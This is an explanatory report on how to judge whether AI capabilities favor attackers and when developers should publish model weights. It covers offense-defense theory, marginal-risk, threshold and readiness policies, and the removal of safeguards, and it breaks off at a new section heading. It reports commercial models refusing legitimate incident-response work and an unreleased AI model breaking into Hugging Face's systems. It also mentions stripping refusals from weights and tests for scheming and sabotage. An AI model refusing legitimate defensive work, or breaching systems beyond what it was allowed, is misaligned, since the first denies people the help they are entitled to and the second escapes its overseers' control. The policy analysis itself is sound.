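# Indicators that an AI capability favors attackers, for decisions on releasing model weights

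## What it means for a capability to favor attackers

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and OpenAI in the United States have all published open-weight models. People often call them "open source", though Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so "open-weight" is more accurate. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface.

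Some AI capabilities are useful both to attackers, who want to cause harm, and to defenders, who want to prevent it. Finding flaws in software is the standard example. A capability favors attackers if they gain more from it than defenders do once everybody has it. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know this beforehand, because it can't take the model back afterwards.

### What a developer gives up

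The developer of a closed model can update its safety filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the whole system down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that the developer loses all of these powers once it publishes the weights. Anyone with a copy can then alter the model, run it on a private machine or pass it on. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, add that the developer can no longer trace an incident back to whoever caused it or fix a fault for everyone at once, because a corrected version reaches only those users who choose to install it.

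Users can also strip out a model's refusals and share the altered copy with many others who lack the skill to make it. But the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect this risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot recall them after release. This makes a wrong release more harmful and is a reason to wait, though it does not determine which releases are wrong. Waiting also keeps defenders from adapting the model and running it on their own machines to find flaws or respond to break-ins. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, lists drafting patches, and analyzing private code that a company cannot send to an outside provider, as credible near-term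 uses.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

The offense–defense balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend, is an idea from the study of war. Its best-known source is a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, summarizes the argument that competition between states gets fiercer when technology, geography or politics makes attacking cheaper and more effective. A state that can easily be overrun has reason to fear its neighbors and to consider striking first. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Jervis meant both the relative effect of money spent on attack and on defense, and the advantage of moving first. Most later writers kept only the relative effect of spending.

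Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1, and a higher ratio means a harder attack. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, applies the same idea to computer networks, with resources in place of armies. In these terms, a capability is offense-dominant if the ratio falls once both sides have it, meaning attackers need less money to beat the same defensive budget.

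Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that nobody could measure the balance at all. History gives those critics considerable support. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and challenged the usual classification of such inventions as offensive or defensive. Damon Coletta's review of Lieber's later book, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports Lieber's finding that armies used new mobility to defend as well as to attack, and found ways around new firepower. Lieber allowed that a technology can occasionally favor one side, so his claim is narrower than the critics'. Still, if scholars cannot agree about the railroad with more than a century of hindsight, a confident verdict on an unreleased AI model deserves suspicion. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence,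 Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that before the First World War most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had moved the balance far toward defense, even though both already existed.

Slayton (2017) argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that offensive advantage should be assessed for a particular cyber operation, with a particular goal, between adversaries whose skills are partly known, rather than for a whole technology. She also includes the value of the outcome, comparing the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's.

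Slayton's test case is Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the Iranian program back by less than three months. Breaking into computers was relatively cheap, but the attackers also had to learn how engineers ran the centrifuges, and much of that knowledge was not written down. Where attackers do seem to have an advantage, she attributes it mainly to their simpler goals and to bad management by defenders. The balance between attack and defense is therefore different for an organization that scans for flaws and installs updates than for one that does neither, even if both run the same software.

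This answer suits a general planning one operation better than a developer publishing weights, who can't choose the adversaries. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five scales for measuring the cyber balance, from a single system facing a threat to the whole internet. Releasing weights affects the largest scale, because it gives the capability to all attackers and defenders at once, whether the target is a well-run bank or an understaffed hospital. The net effect is the sum of all those contests, which no one has calculated.

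### Why the direction can change

Using a fixed spending ratio means assuming that if $3 million beats $1 million, then $6 million beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe dropped this assumption and examined what happens as both sides spend more. Their simplest example is a border wall. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one because attackers can walk around the end, so a defender who doubles its spending may far more than double its protection.

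They then built a small model of the hunt for software flaws. A program contains N flaws. The attacker spends effort A looking for them and the defender spends effort D, in units chosen so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker profits only from a flaw that the defender has missed, which security researchers call a zero-day. The expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

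The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender failed to find. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides have equally good tools and put in equal effort. The attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days at one unit of effort each, 2.5 at five units, 0.9 at nine and none at ten. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, then falls as the defender finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they treat automated flaw-finding as a rise in effort on both sides.

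The result depends on the simplifying assumptions that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws while they search, and that finds grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds when they relax the independence assumption, and that overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps the defender. Overlap seems likely if attacker and defender run the same downloaded model. New code helps the attacker, because defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

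Two other assumptions seem to favor defenders. The formula treats a flaw as useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, but real maintainers have to write a fix and get it onto people's machines. The example above also assumes that both sides cover the program with equal effort. Withers gives a reason to doubt this: the strongest AI capabilities increasingly need heavy computation to run, which a defender may be unable to afford across everything it owns, while an attacker can spend the same money on one part of it.

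So in the model, a shared tool can help attackers at one level of use and defenders at another. The model does not establish where the world's software now falls on the curve. It also does not cover attacks with pathogens, which Garfinkel and Dafoe leave to future work.

### When publishing helps defenders

Publishing has its own literature, separate from that on investing. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor first and the public later. Critics who wanted immediate release also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*,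 thought both sides had adopted ideas from computer security too quickly, and tried to set out what that field's argument for disclosure depends on.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication does little for a state laboratory that could make the discovery unaided, or for someone who cannot follow the paper. It most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not produce it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on whether more people will start working on a remedy, whether one exists, and what it would cost to get it to everyone who needs it.

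Software flaws are relatively easy to fix by these criteria. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a new virus, since some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine. They also cite a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key.

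Even if reporting software flaws helps defenders, publishing the weights of a model with cyber capabilities may not be safe. A report describes one flaw, which the vendor can fix. Published weights give anyone who downloads them a general ability to find flaws, including in software that nobody maintains, and no single patch can counter that ability. Shevlane and Dafoe judged that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security.

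Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, apply the balance to AI systems directly. They treat society as a whole as the party at risk, and name six things that decide whether a system ends up threatening or protecting it:

- raw capability
- who can access the system
- how easily users can adapt it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards it carries
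- the political and regulatory setting

Publishing weights does not change the first of these, but it changes the next four together. One system can also favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another. This complicates a release decision because a developer can assess capabilities one at a time but has to publish them all together.

Opinion on whether offense has the advantage in cyber conflict and biosecurity is tentative. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars of cyber conflict lean toward the view that it does, but have not reached a consensus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Corsi and colleagues leave measurable indicators for their six elements to later research.

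### Four quantities that people confuse

People arguing about open weights often confuse four things. A test score measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks, such as the share of known flaws it finds in a body of code. Uplift is how much better people perform with a model's help than a control group does without it. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. The balance is the comparison between attackers and defenders that the preceding pages of theory are meant to define.

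High test scores, uplift, marginal risk and actual attacks don't always occur together. A model can score well and give an expert no uplift, because the expert could already do the task. It can give a novice a lot of uplift but add little marginal risk, if a model already available to download gives the same help. Even a real new ability may not lead to attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* notes that fear of retaliation holds some attackers back, and a better tool doesn't remove that fear.

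Another difficulty with marginal risk is choosing a baseline, and Zhang reports that evaluators often struggle to agree on one. Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of the exercise, because they think a researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to adopt, and set aside the argument that a publication adds only a little to what is already out or that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every developer compares its release with the previous one, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing.

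A high score on a flaw-finding test cannot establish offense dominance, because defenders can use the same model. If a model finds nearly every flaw in a test set, a maintainer who runs it gets much the same list as an attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a better model raises both A and D, so the number of zero-days may rise or fall.

Whether the capability favors attackers depends on factors outside the test. The maintainer has full access to the system, as Slayton points out, and the attacker usually does not. But the attacker needs only one flaw that it can turn into an exploit (working code that makes the software do something its owner did not permit), while the maintainer has to check every report, including the false ones. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* warns that a cheap model that produces many imprecise candidate flaws can lower the cost of generating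 them but raise the cost of dealing with them. A score that counts only the flaws found would not include that second cost.

Researchers can measure the balance between attackers and defenders more directly after the fact. *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) describes a project by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that tracks trends in figures already published by security companies and the FBI. They found that defenders were doing better than expected on threats and software vulnerabilities, but they found no matching improvement in the harm done. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights does not have this kind of data for that model.

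The available indicators are measurable quantities that serve as evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. The rate at which a model builds working exploits is a test score. Trials that compare novices with and without a model measure uplift. Tamper resistance, which is how well safeguards survive changes to the weights, bears on marginal risk because it affects how much dangerous ability a release provides. Wet-lab bottlenecks, the laboratory steps that can stop a biological project even when the information is available, also bear on marginal risk. The open-weight lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. People calculate it by comparing test scores and use it to estimate marginal risk. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cautions that this lag is different from the time a given attacker would need to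 find a substitute. Only the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' machines, directly measures part of the balance, and it covers only the defenders' side.

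## Three views of what should decide an open release

A developer with good figures for all these indicators still needs a rule for acting on them, and researchers, companies and governments have proposed three. The marginal-risk view is that developers should publish a model unless evidence shows that the release would add to the harm people can already do with other tools. The threshold view is that developers should hold a model back once a worst-case test puts its abilities above a set level, because a release is permanent. The readiness view is that developers should consider both the model's abilities and how prepared defenders are, and widen access as defenders catch up.

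### Release unless evidence shows added risk

The marginal-risk view starts from what people lose when weights stay private. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open weights let a hospital or bank adapt a model to its own records without sending them to anyone, let scientists repeat an experiment after a company has retired the hosted version, and make it harder for a few suppliers to dominate. They also reviewed seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but can't show on its own that open models make society less safe.

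Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk "the critical question" for policymakers. They warned that licensing rules and liability for downstream harm would burden open developers most, and thought some controls work better further downstream. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* gives examples: social media platforms can moderate content, security companies can fix flaws, and sellers of fertilizer and synthetic biology services can control the ingredients of weapons.

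Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modeling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system and how. The framework has six steps, which are easiest to follow with one threat in mind, such as a phishing email tailored to its victim.

1. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is likely to be. A lone scammer and a state agency have different methods and budgets.
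2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Scammers already write such emails by hand.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, after allowing for existing risks and defenses. The comparison can be with web search, a closed model or some other baseline.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with tools built on open models.
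6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve and how cheap they will be to run.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases. They found considerable added risk for digitally altered sexual images of real people, because open image models had already produced vast numbers of them, non-experts could use the adapted versions, and many of the models could run on a phone. They found little added risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years, the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws, and defenders had better access to the systems being searched.

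The cybersecurity verdict, from February 2024, rested on three assumptions: defenders would keep getting the best tools, they would invest in using them, and better models would not change the balance dramatically. The last assumption now looks doubtful. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Anyone deciding whether to release an open model with that ability would have to repeat the six steps.

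The framework also isn't enough to decide a release, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It provides no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk or to account for what is lost by not releasing, and it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A developer or government also needs a default for cases where the evidence is thin.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, proposed that the government monitor open weights and prepare to respond, rather than restrict or promote them. NTIA's *Recommendations* state that the evidence on marginal risk at the time neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be appropriate. A ban would also have cut off some of the research that could settle the question.

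Under NTIA's plan, the government would keep at least one leading indicator for every risk on its list, including the unlikely ones, along with a threshold for that indicator and a set of possible responses. It would collect evidence and act when an indicator passed its threshold. A leading indicator is an early sign of a capability that open models don't have yet but will. The most obvious one is what the best closed models can do now. Others are social, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can get the physical materials for a weapon. The responses range from better spam filters to a ban on publishing certain weights.

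NTIA gave particular attention to the open-weight lag, which it called the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before an ability appears in an open model. The plan therefore requires the government to decide within that lag, which is short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites a July 2026 estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. NTIA also reported that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

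### Small steps from a moving baseline

The main objection to the marginal-risk view is that small increases in risk add up when the baseline in step four is always the latest open model. Suppose a developer accepts any release that raises the risk of some attack by no more than 5 percent. Fifteen consecutive releases at that limit would more than double the risk, without anyone having decided that double was acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this point to open weights and calls comparison with one's own previous open release "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

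Developers don't agree on a baseline for measuring marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model as possible baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which of the two they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes the use of marginal risk as inconsistent.

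One reply is to fix the baseline at a set date, so that last month's release can't be used to justify this month's. But against a 2023 baseline, for example, a model that only matches one already free to download may look dangerous, even though withholding it would not make the capability any less available.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests a way to use both kinds of comparison. Companies or regulators would first decide how much total risk they can tolerate, then use marginal risk to see how much each release adds toward that limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

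Total risk also does not have to rise with every release. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defenses could keep marginal risk low even as models become more helpful to attackers. The fifth step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework is meant to examine this possibility. The objection therefore defeats one use of marginal risk, in which a developer considers only the latest open model. It is weaker against NTIA's version, in which the government writes down its thresholds in advance, provided that officials don't raise a threshold whenever a model gets near it.

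### Hold back at a capability threshold

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for withholding some models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that openness had served most software and most AI models well. But they argued that some models likely to arrive soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not release such models openly, at least at first. Developers could pursue many of the same benefits in other ways, such as by giving researchers controlled access.

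Kapoor and colleagues found that the 2023 report's analysis of cyberattacks included neither the existing level of risk nor evidence of what open models would add to it. Supporters of thresholds can reasonably answer that the most direct evidence of harm from an open model comes from people misusing it after the weights are out, but a developer can test what the model can do before release, under the worst conditions it can arrange.

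OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a company can turn this into a policy. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if there is a plausible route from it to harm on that scale and a way to measure it. The harm must also be new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area it tracks.

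| Threshold | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Strong safeguards against misuse before outside release, and strong security during development |
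| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work without human intervention | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The High threshold for biology includes a marginal-risk test, since it measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. But that baseline stays fixed, and crossing the threshold triggers the requirements even if nobody has shown actual harm.

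OpenAI can use filters, account checks and monitoring to meet the High requirements for a hosted model. These safeguards don't carry over when someone downloads the weights. A High result therefore nearly rules out open release, unless a safeguard inside the weights can survive tampering. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested them with malicious fine-tuning, in which it tried to elicit as much harm as an adversary could.

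Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for concern for an open model than for a hosted one with the same abilities. They reason that access controls on a hosted service reduce the risk somewhat, whereas an open release reaches all users at once, from casual to well-funded. They would also judge an open model by the most a well-resourced group could get out of its weights, rather than by its behavior on the day of release.

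In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had determined that its unreleased model Astra may have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where developers usually publish open models. For Astra, OpenAI set up monitors that read the model's reasoning as it works and alert a security team, which can interrupt it. That safeguard, too, works only while the developer runs the model itself.

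Even people who favor thresholds disagree about where to set the one for open weights. Some of those who worry most about humanity losing control of far more capable AI would allow the release of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. They concede that such a release could lead to many deaths. But they expect open models to help safety researchers outside the big companies and to show the public what AI can do, and they think both effects reduce the chance of a much larger catastrophe later. By this reasoning, release probably does more harm than good once models can greatly speed up AI research, keep themselves running and spreading without help, or accelerate the design of new biological weapons.

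This argument depends on a high estimate of the danger from later systems. Someone who expects companies and governments to handle those systems competently has little reason to accept the deaths. The argument also depends on companies giving outsiders poor access to closed models. If safety researchers could study and modify those models under supervision, they could do much of the same work without anyone publishing the weights.

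### When other developers publish anyway

The main objection to the threshold view is that a threshold binds only the developer that adopts it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to open an advanced model, so one company can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent with minimal evaluation. It also reports that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a similar case. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models within weeks of a comparable model that its developer had assessed under internal rules, but neither company presented comparable evaluations.

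If attackers can download a close substitute, withholding a model's weights does little to stop them and may still harm defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes how Hugging Face's staff investigated a break-in at the company in July 2026. They wanted AI agents to help reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open model that they ran on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. The incident shows that a closed provider's safeguards can hinder a defender during a live emergency, but not how often this happens, and nobody ran a matched comparison.

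OpenAI partly accepts the objection. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, its own safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, and it acknowledges the change publicly. As of October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

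Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can apply such a clause reliably. The company would have to establish that the rival model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Checking the rival's capabilities is easier when the rival has published its weights, since anyone can then test the model. The total risk is harder to judge because some harms grow with the number of people using risky models, and because two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than either is alone.

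A rival model that people can already download also differs from one that somebody may publish next year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A forecast that everyone will release then helps cause those releases.

A rival model that is already public may not be a substitute for everyone. In July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips, and few amateurs own that much hardware. Many attackers and defenders who can't run Kimi K3 could use a smaller model of equal ability, so the developer of such a model could not dismiss the added risk of releasing it just because Kimi K3 is already public.

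### Judge whether defenders are ready

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, set out its position on July 31, 2026, after releasing two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It argues that whether a release is safe depends on the model and on the world it enters, so a developer has to assess both.

One question is whether the model is safe. The developer tests which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The other question is whether the ecosystem is ready, which for Thinking Machines Lab means having layers of defense. Organizations need to patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers need to build tools that use AI models to strengthen defenses at scale.

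The company thinks defenders need capable models to prepare for capable models, but that every expansion of access adds people who could misuse them. It proposes releasing models in stages, with options such as a monitored programming interface, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer should "choose the most open option the evidence supports". The stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. A model that is too risky to open today may become less risky as defenses improve.

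Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal-risk framework, gave a more general reason for looking beyond the model in their 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property". A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a scam, because the difference lies in who sends the email, to whom, and what the link in it does. They concluded that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in the systems that scan email. Similarly, a request to search a program for vulnerabilities looks much the same whether a maintainer or an intruder makes it.

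Their argument is a good reason to examine defenses, but it does not show that a release should wait for better ones. Someone could equally conclude that governments and companies should improve defenses while developers keep publishing.

Tse and colleagues make release depend on defenses. They consider four things: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand and recover from that harm. A release is too dangerous when the first three combined exceed what society can withstand and recover from. The same model could therefore be too dangerous for one society but acceptable for another, or become acceptable in the same society a year later. They sort models into three zones: green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for suspension.

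The Inkling assessment is the company's own example of its approach. It tested the two models in three ways:

- Its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and hacking, a broad set of other misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages.
- Four outside organizations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI examined weapons and cybersecurity, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tried to get the model to break the company's rules, and Handshake AI covered suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
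- A fine-tuning study tried to draw out the worst the models could do.

The internal results were similar to those of other open models. The company concluded from the three sets of tests that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

That conclusion answers the marginal-risk question, with other open models as the baseline. Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling was not among the most capable models, so it based its decision mainly on whether release would add to existing risk. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. Because it had found no new danger, it did not have to show that hospitals, software maintainers or anyone else were ready for one. The part of its approach that differs from the marginal-risk view has not yet been tested on a frontier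 model.

Such a test would face the main objection to the readiness view, that there is no agreed measure of readiness. Thinking Machines Lab names layers of defense but doesn't say what level of defense is sufficient. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment and reject separate tests for each of their four factors. A developer eager to publish could therefore judge society ready, and one that earns its money from hosted access could judge it unready, without either breaking a rule.

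Supporters can reply that some parts of readiness can be measured, even if readiness as a whole cannot. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying early access for defenders to concrete milestones, such as tested patches, the number of systems protected and the share of widely used open-source components covered. Capability thresholds also involve a guess about readiness. OpenAI justifies its High threshold in cybersecurity by saying that removing bottlenecks for attackers may upset the current balance between offense and defense, and the capability level at which that happens depends on how good the defense is. A company that uses a fixed threshold makes this judgment once. Repeating it, as the readiness view requires, lets a company adapt as defenses improve but also gives it more chances to rationalize a release.

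### Who gets delayed

Both the objection to thresholds and the case for giving defenders early access depend on how long withholding a model delays different people. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey models these delays mathematically. A laboratory already has an AI model useful for attack and defense, and must choose whether to keep it on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with default safeguards, or publish it with minimal restrictions.

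The model includes three groups. Sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model, by stealing weights, for example, or using a foreign release. Defenders can look for one too. Opportunistic attackers have few other options and become more numerous as access gets easier. Each of the first two groups finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its chance of still being without one after t years is e^(−λt). If the laboratory publishes, everyone has the model at once, and a group's expected gain at that date is

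gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Release adds most for those who would otherwise still be waiting.

In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After one year of withholding, 61 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have one, so publishing a model equally useful to both would help defenders more. Different rates can easily reverse this. At 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release after a year would add about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full value of the model in either case.

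The same method gives the chance that a head start for defenders works, meaning that they put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year and the head start lasts τ years, then

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited one could not do better than one in nine. A long embargo is no use if defenders don't finish their work during it.

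Commey compares the four policies by adding up the benefits and harms of each over time, and subtracts a one-time penalty from the open policies because nobody can recall the weights. In the baseline, a head start of 1.72 years does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. He then tries 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Conditions that favor it | Share of combinations in which it does best |
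|---|---|---|
| Keep the model hosted | Severe opportunistic misuse, and sophisticated attackers who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | Fairly high opportunistic misuse, with broad access still valuable to defenders | 31.3% |
| Publish with default safeguards | Moderate opportunistic misuse | 43.6% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | Very little opportunistic misuse | 6.8% |

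These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey assumes for the inputs, which are not estimated from data. Hosted access does best in 7.7 percent of combinations when he narrows the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widens them.

The amount of opportunistic misuse affects how often hosted access wins more than the speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Hosted access wins 2.5 percent of the time in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, and 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. It wins 25.3 percent of the time in the quarter where sophisticated attackers are slowest to find substitutes, and 12.9 percent in the quarter where they are fastest. Within this model, then, showing that a hostile state will get the capability anyway does not settle the case for publishing, because the number of less capable attackers whom publication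 would enable matters more.

Two of the assumptions fit the dispute over rival releases poorly. The first is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a rival's open release supplies both groups on the same day. The second is the baseline's assumption that opportunistic misuse under hosted access is 4 percent of its level under minimally restricted release. That makes sense if the only substitutes are stolen or expensive. But if a rival has published an equally capable model that runs on cheap hardware, opportunistic attackers already have it, and withholding protects against them much less than the 4 percent figure implies.

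### The factual questions that separate the views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how many deaths from misuse a society should risk for wider access to AI. A large part of it, though, is about facts that people could in principle find out. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, and the disputes over thresholds and baselines add others. The ones that would do most to move a reasonable person from one view to another are these:

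- How long would each kind of attacker need to obtain an adequate substitute, by any route? If the answer is a few weeks for nearly all of them, one developer's threshold achieves little. If it is years for most, a threshold can prevent a lot of harm.
- How many people could do serious damage only with a model they can freely download? This depends on whether a novice with a model can complete a dangerous task at all, and on whether laboratory work or some other practical obstacle stops those who have the information. A low number favors the marginal-risk view.
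- How much misuse do built-in safeguards still deter once the weights are public? If they hold up, a developer could open a model that has crossed a threshold. If anyone can cheaply remove them, it has to treat the model as though they were not there.
- How quickly do defenders turn access into protection that works on real machines, and do many independent defenders achieve more than a selected few? A head start is worth having only if the selected group is fast and covers most of what attackers would target.
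- How often do hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, and how long does it take to get an exception? Frequent refusals and long waits would raise the cost of withholding.
- How close does a worst-case test before release come to what determined users later get out of the model? The threshold view relies on this more than the others do, because a developer that underestimates its model will publish it and then have no way to correct the mistake.

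## How easily safeguards are removed from open models

Researchers have proposed dozens of safeguards meant to keep working after a model's weights are published, and other researchers have undone most of those they retested, usually with few resources. The most promising approach so far is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, though researchers disagree about how much protection that adds.

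### Why holding the weights is enough

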